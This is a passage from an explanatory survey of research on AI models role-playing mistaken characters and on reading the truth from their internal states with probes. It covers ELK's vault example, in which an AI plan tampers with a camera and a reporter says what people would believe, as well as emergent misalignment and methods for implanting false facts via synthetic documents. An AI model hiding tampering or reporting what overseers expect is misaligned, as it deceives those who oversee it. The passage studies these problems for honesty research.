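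Further training can teach a model to stay in character and predict people better if it is designed to do so. Do and colleagues trained two small models on invented conversations in which pupils changed their minds only after relevant feedback. This raised Qwen3-4B's selective flip score by 0.555 on the arithmetic problems and 0.25 on a set of real multiple-choice questions, and Llama3.1-8B's by 0.447 and 0.09. Much of the improvement carried over when they trained a model on one set of problems and tested it on the other. Binz and colleagues report a broader success with Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments, which also became better at predicting people in experiments it hadn't seen.

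### Making the model forget

Some researchers try to make the model itself less competent. *PS²* (2026) trains a deliberately weak student model on invented conceptual and procedural errors, without using real students' answers. *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (Song, Guo and Lin, 2026) uses unlearning, which aims to remove particular knowledge from a trained model.

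They started with Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, and 2,074 multiple-choice questions about Python. They trained the model to prefer plausible wrong answers to the right one on topics they wanted it to forget, while trying to preserve its performance on others. Its accuracy fell from about 85% to 75% after the mildest treatment and to below 50% after the strongest ones. Training on the forgotten questions, or on explanations from an AI coach, then restored only some of the lost accuracy.

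Song and colleagues treat this recovery as a simulated student learning again. But they had trained the model to give wrong answers, so it may have retained the right ones. To distinguish learning from recovery, they could test whether the same lessons take longer to work on a similar model that never learned Python.

Even a model that had completely forgotten how to add wouldn't necessarily play a pupil realistically. It could still fail to reproduce a particular pupil's mistake, such as never carrying, and it would be worse at predicting a pupil who usually gets sums right.

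A cleaner method for historical characters would be to train a model only on text from before a cut-off date. A model trained on nothing written after 1727, the year Newton died, couldn't reveal Marie Curie's discoveries. The developers would have to exclude modern introductions and footnotes, and they would have far less text to work with. The model could still reveal things that Newton's contemporaries knew but he didn't.

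Such a model could also help separate required from incidental knowledge. Researchers could compare it with a model trained on the same old texts plus modern ones, and test both on letters from Newton's time that neither had seen. If the old-text model predicted the letters just as well, the later knowledge wasn't required. If it did worse, the modern texts might have helped the other model by supplying facts the writers lacked, or just by making it better at predicting text in general. The method wouldn't work for the pupil's sums, because texts from every period contain correct addition.

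## Can the truth be read out while the model speaks as a mistaken character?

Developers who simulate pupils try to keep the right answers out of the pupils' replies, but other people want those answers. When a model writes a pupil's wrong answer, 75, a researcher may want to know whether the model has also worked out the correct answer, 85. Someone whose chatbot repeats customers' mistakes may want the corrections. Both need a readout, a way to get the model's information about the truth while the character says something else.

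A readout can go wrong by learning to predict what a mistaken person would believe. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains this with an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. An AI system considers complicated plans for running the vault's machinery, and a predictor predicts what the camera will show after each plan. Some plans might let a thief take the diamond and make the camera show a false picture. To predict that picture, the predictor has to represent the tampering in some form, but a person watching the video would think the diamond is safe.

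Suppose the developers add a second output to the predictor, called a reporter, which uses the same internal calculations to answer questions about the diamond. They train it on easy cases, where people are sure of the answer, and hope it will also be right in hard ones. Two kinds of reporter would do equally well in this training because they give the same answers in easy cases. The direct translator puts the predictor's information about the room into human terms, while the human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video. It isn't obvious which one training would produce. After a well-hidden theft, the direct translator would answer that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator would answer that it is safe.

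Mistakes in the training answers favour the simulator. Suppose people answer many yes/no questions and get 2% of them wrong. A translator that can't foresee these errors does best by giving the true answer a probability of 0.98, for an average log loss of about 0.14 bits per answer. A simulator that predicts every answer, including the wrong ones, has a loss of zero. Log loss favours the simulator for the same reason that it favours predicting 75 for the pupil who never carries.

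*ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the report, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. The vault's predictor might store what is at each point in space, while a person thinks of the diamond as "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag". Sums and well-known facts need little such translation, so experiments that use them test an easier version of the problem.

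### Alice and Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested whether probes can read the truth from a model that is giving wrong answers. They trained language models to judge statements correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and by a faulty rule when it contained the name Bob. In the addition task, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. For 37 + 48 = 95, Alice should answer "false" and Bob "true". They trained eight base models on each of 12 tasks, which produced 96 models.

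The researchers trained probes on the models' internal states from Alice's prompts, with the right answers as labels. On those prompts, the right answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe could learn to read either one. Bob's prompts can show which one it learned, because the two answers can differ there.

To score a probe, Mallen and colleagues used the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Call this score A. They compared it with a floor, from a probe trained to predict Bob's answers on Bob's prompts, and a ceiling, from a probe trained to predict the right answers on Alice's prompts. The share of the gap that a probe recovers is

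(A − A_floor) / (A_ceiling − A_floor)

On average, the floor was 0.53 and the ceiling 0.89. The best kind of probe, trained only on Alice's prompts, recovered 89% of the gap on Bob's, a score of about 0.85. In a harder test, the researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's, and the best kind recovered 75%.

Probes on the middle layers usually still gave the right answer on Bob's prompts, but probes on later layers sometimes gave Bob's answer instead. The truth was easier to read from the middle layers, before the model had finished computing Bob's answer.

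Mallen and colleagues also tried two unsupervised methods, which look for a pattern in the internal states without using labels. When they fitted these methods to Alice's easy questions, each recovered 54% of the gap on Bob's hard ones. When they fitted them to all the data, as the methods were meant to be used, they recovered only 15% and 36%. So both methods worked better on examples chosen for their reliable answers, even though they were designed not to need such answers.

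The truth was about as easy to read out when predicting Bob didn't require it as when it did. The addition task requires it because Bob's rule starts from the correct sum. In two other tasks, a model could follow Bob's rule without the right answer. In one, he decides whether a city is in the Northern Hemisphere by checking whether it lies east of Greenwich. In the other, he decides whether one sentence contradicts another by looking for words such as "not" and "never". The best kind of probe recovered 92% of the gap in the addition task, 91% in the hemisphere task and 98% in the contradiction task.

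The training probably explains this. Each model learned Bob's answers and Alice's right answers to the same kinds of question together, and only a name in the prompt showed which to give, so training favored computing both. Bob's answers also tended to stay readable when the model was answering as Alice, since probes trained on them usually still recovered them from Alice's prompts. A model trained from scratch on Bob alone would be a better test of what predicting a mistaken character requires.

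### Characters from the past

Bob is an artificial character with a single faulty rule. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) studied more familiar characters with whole sets of outdated beliefs. The characters were ten historical figures, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and Thucydides, and five general types, such as a Victorian spiritualist.

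For each character, an AI model wrote 120 false statements that the character would have believed and 120 false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have believed that light waves travel through an invisible substance called the luminiferous aether. Since both sets are false, a probe that responds only to truth should respond to both in the same way.

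The researchers trained their probe on 800 true and 800 false statements about plain facts. They rescaled its readings so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. If role-play changed what the model represents as true, the readings for Darwin's false beliefs should move towards 1.

They used five methods to give a model a character or outlook:

1. A system prompt described the character, their era, their way of speaking and the limits of their knowledge.
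2. The prompt contained up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life, without naming the character.
3. The researchers fine-tuned the model on 300 answers written in character.
4. In a deeper kind of character training, the model learned to prefer replies that fitted a written account of the character's voice and worldview over its own usual replies. It then trained on the character's descriptions of themselves.
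5. The researchers trained the model on bad medical advice, which can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects too. This effect is known as emergent misalignment, and it involves no historical character.

Sturgeon and colleagues tested how firmly a model held to a claim by writing the claim into the model's reply and then challenging it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." They also asked questions whose answers depended on the claim. The table shows the results for the three kinds of training on Llama 3.3 70B.

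| Training | Shift of false claims towards "true" | Defended the claim when challenged | Reasoned as if the claim were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on role-play | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Deeper character training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Training that produced broad misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The fine-tuned models took on the character's identity in 98% of their answers to questions about who they were. When challenged, they often withdrew a claim without dropping the character, but they defended 65% of the true statements that the character would have accepted. A probe could therefore still score most of these falsehoods as less true than real facts while the model spoke fluently as someone who believed them.

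The character did affect the readings. The system prompt lowered them for every kind of statement, including true ones, but lowered them least for falsehoods the character believed. The other three ways of inducing a historical character had the same selective effect.

Deeper character training also lowered the readings for modern truths that the character's era would have rejected, and it made the Llama models deny modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did. After such training, a readout may reflect some of the character's views because the model now treats them as closer to the truth.

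The rows of the table aren't strictly comparable. The +0.28 comes from statements that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible, but the 56% also covers harmless topics. The misaligned model defended false claims at high rates on those topics too. This may partly reflect a general tendency to defend any claim, although the model defended true statements less often, at 35%. The +0.12, measured at layer 30, is how much further the character's beliefs moved than the falsehoods the character would have rejected. At the deeper layer used for the misaligned model, the difference was +0.20. The deeper layer deserves more weight because the original model's probe couldn't distinguish true from false statements in chat format at layers 24 to 30.

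The amount of training doesn't explain the difference between role-play and misalignment. Sturgeon and colleagues trained a model on one character, the mathematician Ada Lovelace, with the same method and number of examples (7,049) as a misaligned model. The Lovelace model showed a shift of +0.17 and defended 3% of its false claims, while the misaligned model showed a shift of +0.44 and defended 46%.

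### False facts that look true

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used the same Llama model but gave it false facts instead of characters. The 24 false facts ranged from plausible recent news to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. One was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

In one method, a persuasive system prompt presented the false fact as true. In another, the researchers trained the model on 40,000 generated documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that all treated the false fact as true. They then applied a standard truth probe to pairs of statements, one true and one false. They counted a false fact as successfully implanted if the probe classified the false statement as true and the true one as false.

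Both methods often succeeded, except with the most absurd claims. By this measure, a prompt alone could make a falsehood look true inside the model. But when Slocum and colleagues told the prompted model to answer from common sense and first principles, or had another model argue against the claim, the prompted model often returned to the truth. The models trained on documents usually kept the false claim. A standard probe gave similar readings in both cases, so it couldn't distinguish a claim the model would soon abandon from one it would keep.

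Stricter probes did better. The researchers implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model, and also tested 20 facts they hadn't implanted. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 facts and tested it on the one left out. The probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods. They missed the most plausible ones learned from documents, including every false fact about events after the model's original training.

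To build this probe, the researchers needed labelled examples of implanted falsehoods as well as ordinary facts. Even then, it may have detected something other than falsehood. They examined one such probe and found that part of it responded to hypothetical scenarios and part to how normal a text seemed. The generated documents also contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe could have used those words to identify the false facts.

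### Why do the probes disagree?

Both teams found that models give up prompted claims under pressure, so they disagree mainly about the probes. The probes in one study classified a prompted falsehood about cakes as true, while role-play training in the other barely changed the probe readings for Darwin's beliefs.

Slocum and colleagues tried 20 prompts for each fact and kept the most convincing one, so the model read a detailed case for the exact claim they later tested. Sturgeon and colleagues' prompt for Darwin described his era, manner and knowledge but didn't list the test statements, so the model had to infer what he would have thought about each one.

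The two teams also measured the effect differently. Suppose a true statement has a reading of 0.52 and a false one 0.48, and the probe classifies anything above 0.5 as true. If the true statement falls to 0.47 and the false one rises to 0.53, Slocum and colleagues would count a complete success, while Sturgeon and colleagues would report a shift of only 0.05. This difference in method could explain some of the disagreement about plausible facts, whose readings may start close together, but not the disagreement about facts whose readings start far apart.

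The two studies also differed in where the statement appeared. Slocum and colleagues put it in the model's answer, while Sturgeon and colleagues put it in the user's message. This probably doesn't explain the different results, because Sturgeon and colleagues got much the same results when they repeated their analysis with the statement in the answer. But their main readings come from a model processing a claim in character, not composing the character's own words. Mallen and colleagues came closer to studying the model as it composes those words, because many of their probes read its state just before it answered as Bob.

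The subject of the conversation may matter more. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) replayed conversations to Gemma 3 27B as if the model had taken part in them. In one, the model's lines described the spiritual power of chakras and ended with a claim to be a god. The researchers then measured how strongly the model's internal representations marked the answers to yes/no questions as factual.

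The readings stayed roughly correct throughout on basic science questions, but on questions about chakras they reversed, so that false answers looked more factual than true ones. The model's own accuracy followed the same pattern, falling from 78% to zero on the chakra questions but only from 99% to 95% on general ones. In another conversation, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the readings on that subject switched back and forth as the speaker changed.

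Explicit fiction had much less effect. After a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, the readings for questions about the story hardly changed. Lampinen and colleagues think the model adapts more when the conversation suggests that the model itself has been playing a role.

This could reconcile the other two studies. Slocum and colleagues insisted on one claim in a prompt and then tested that claim, so their tests resembled the questions about chakras. Most of Darwin's 120 false beliefs would never have come up in his prompt or training examples, so they were more like the general questions. But Lampinen and colleagues used only a few conversations, and nobody has tested this explanation directly. Researchers could do so by giving the same model a character prompt and a persuasive prompt for the same claims, then using the same probe and scoring method for both.

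The findings suggest that a probe trained on ordinary arithmetic could fail on our pupil's sums. After a page of sums done without carrying, 75 is the expected answer to 37 + 48, and the probe might classify it as true. The same probe could still classify "Paris is the capital of France" correctly on that page, so testing it on unrelated facts would wrongly suggest that it works on the sums too.

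### Truth, plausibility or someone's opinion?

The main objection to all these experiments is that a truth probe may be tracking something other than truth. True statements are usually also more plausible, more common in text and more widely believed, so a probe could learn any of these properties instead. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that their probe may track how coherent or likely a statement is. On their probe, the false beliefs of the character's era averaged about 0.38 before fine-tuning on role-play and 0.43 afterwards. Even the first reading was well above that of typical falsehoods, perhaps because these beliefs sounded plausible.

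Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can easily learn a speaker's opinion. They gave models film reviews and used unsupervised methods to classify each review as positive or negative. The methods worked until the researchers added a sentence giving a randomly chosen opinion from an expert called Alice. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

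In another experiment, according to the prompt, Alice always gives a wrong answer when a text is about a company, because she dislikes capitalism. Alice hadn't yet answered the question being tested, but with one leading method, nearly half the probes predicted the wrong answer she would give about companies, while the rest gave the correct one. The probes differed only in their random starting values.

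The method in question, contrast-consistent search, relies on the idea that knowledge is consistent. If a statement is probably true, its negation is probably false. Let p⁺ be the probability that the probe gives to "yes" as the answer to a question, and p⁻ the probability it gives to "no". The method minimises

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second penalises uncertainty. Let h be any property of the question that is either 1 or 0, such as whether Alice would say yes. If the probe sets p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h, both terms are zero, whether or not Alice is right. Her opinions are as consistent as the facts, so we can't tell from consistency which of them a probe has found.

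Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probe in their film experiment may not represent Alice's opinion. It could instead detect whether the text uses "positive" or "negative" twice, or each word once.

Probes trained with correct labels did well throughout these experiments. But the labels help only if Alice is wrong in some of the training examples. If she is always right, her opinion fits the labels perfectly, and the probe may learn to detect her opinion instead of the truth.

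Sturgeon and colleagues reply to this objection by training a second probe to distinguish the falsehoods a character would believe from those the character would reject. It was 95% accurate. The cosine between its direction in the model's internal space and the truth probe's direction was −0.003, where 1 means the directions are the same and 0 means they are at right angles. Whether the character would agree with a statement and whether the statement is true therefore seem to be separate properties inside the model.

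That number is less decisive than it looks. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, point out that a model's internal states vary a great deal in a few directions and hardly at all in most others. Ordinary cosine treats all directions alike. They recommend a version that takes this variation into account, where a and b are the two probes' directions and Σ is the covariance of the internal states:

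aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

The corrected measure is the correlation between the two probes' scores. Suppose the states have two uncorrelated dimensions, with variances of 100 and 1. The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, so their ordinary cosine is 0. But the corrected value is 99/101, or 0.98, so the two probes would give almost the same readings. In Ying and colleagues' tests, the corrected measure accounted for 98% of the variation in how well a probe trained on one set of statements worked on another, while ordinary cosine accounted for 56%.

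Sturgeon and colleagues have better evidence from a different check. They removed the direction for the character's agreement from the internal states and remeasured the shift caused by deeper character training. In Llama, 61% of the shift remained, compared with 78% in the smaller Qwen 3 8B, so the shift didn't only reflect what the character would say. Neither check rules out plausibility as an explanation, because plausibility may have its own direction.

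Ying and colleagues also tested whether truth probes work when a speaker isn't trying to be accurate. Their probes transferred well between definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics, but did little better than chance, at about 0.55, when a model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. The score was about the same on statements that followed the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world."

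The second result needs careful interpretation because that test counted true statements as lies. The user had asked for falsehoods, so a true statement broke the expectation. A probe that tracked truth would have scored near 0, and one that tracked the user's expectation would have scored near 1. These probes tracked neither reliably. A single probe trained on every kind of example did well on all of them, but it had learned to mark true statements as lies when the speaker was supposed to be dishonest. It is therefore useful for detecting unexpected answers, but its output doesn't directly show whether a statement is true.

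### Asking, probing and retraining

The simplest way to get the right answer is to end the role-play and ask for it, which requires no access to the model's internal states. This often works when the mistake belongs to a temporary role, as with Slocum and colleagues' prompted facts. Most of the models that leaked secrets in character could say, out of character, what the character had perceived. Asking works less well when training has changed the model's ordinary answers, as the training on documents did. The model may work out the answer only when asked, but this doesn't matter to someone who only wants the answer.

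A probe can read a model's internal states during the role-play, without a new question that might change them. The researcher needs access to those states and a set of statements with trusted labels, ideally including some from similar role-play. Sturgeon and colleagues used 1,600 labelled statements. A probe may also no longer fit the model after further training. Sturgeon and colleagues measured the effect of deeper character training on Llama at +0.20 with a probe retrained on the new model, but at only +0.04 with the original model's probe and scale. A direction that is good for reading the truth may also have little effect on the model's answers. When Ying and colleagues pushed a model along their most general truth direction, its preference for correct answers became slightly weaker.

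Researchers can also train a readout on right answers from the character's own contexts, rather than relying on one trained elsewhere to transfer. When Mallen and colleagues trained a probe this way on Bob's prompts, it recovered 98% of the gap. Retraining output layers in the same way recovered strong moves from a chess model set to play weakly. But this approach requires right answers for the cases where the character is wrong. A flexible readout might also compute the answer itself. If the model's internal states contain the numbers 37 and 48, for example, the readout could learn to add them, and its success would then show little about whether the model had added them.

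| Method | What it needs | What trusted answers are for | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking out of character | A model that answers honestly outside the role | Checking its replies | The model may work out the answer only when asked, or repeat a falsehood it has learned |
| Probing | Internal states and labelled statements | Training the probe and testing it during role-play | The probe may follow plausibility or the character's opinion |
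| Retraining a readout | Internal states and right answers where the character is wrong | Training on the character's own mistakes | The readout may solve the problem itself, or copy errors in the labels |

Trusted answers are easy to get for sums and chess, because a calculator or a chess engine can supply them. They are hardest to get for questions that a model can answer and people can't, which is where a readout would be most useful. Farquhar and colleagues point out that methods using labels would still need accurate ones in such cases. Training a probe on easy questions and applying it to hard ones is a partial solution, and Mallen and colleagues' figure of 75% is encouraging. But they could measure that result only because they had the correct answers to the hard questions.

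A more modest aim is to detect that something is wrong without finding the right answer. Mallen and colleagues recorded the usual pattern of probe readings across the layers on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far other readings departed from it. With the best probes, one of Bob's hard questions looked more unusual than one of Alice's 95% of the time. This method needs no examples of Bob's mistakes, but it needs a set of cases where the model behaves normally.

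The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes another proposal, to reward reporters that respond to what is really happening. For example, a camera might show the same safe diamond in two worlds, but in one of them a thief has hacked the camera and stolen the diamond. A human simulator must give the same answers in both worlds, because it relies on what a person would see.

A similar test is possible with the pupil who never carries. The pupil writes 75 for both 37 + 48 and 35 + 40, though only the second answer is correct. A readout that reports the pupil's answers will give 75 both times, while one that reports the truth will give 85 and then 75. But a readout that gave 95 and then 65 would also distinguish the two sums, so researchers would still need to know some of the right answers to identify the one that reports the truth.
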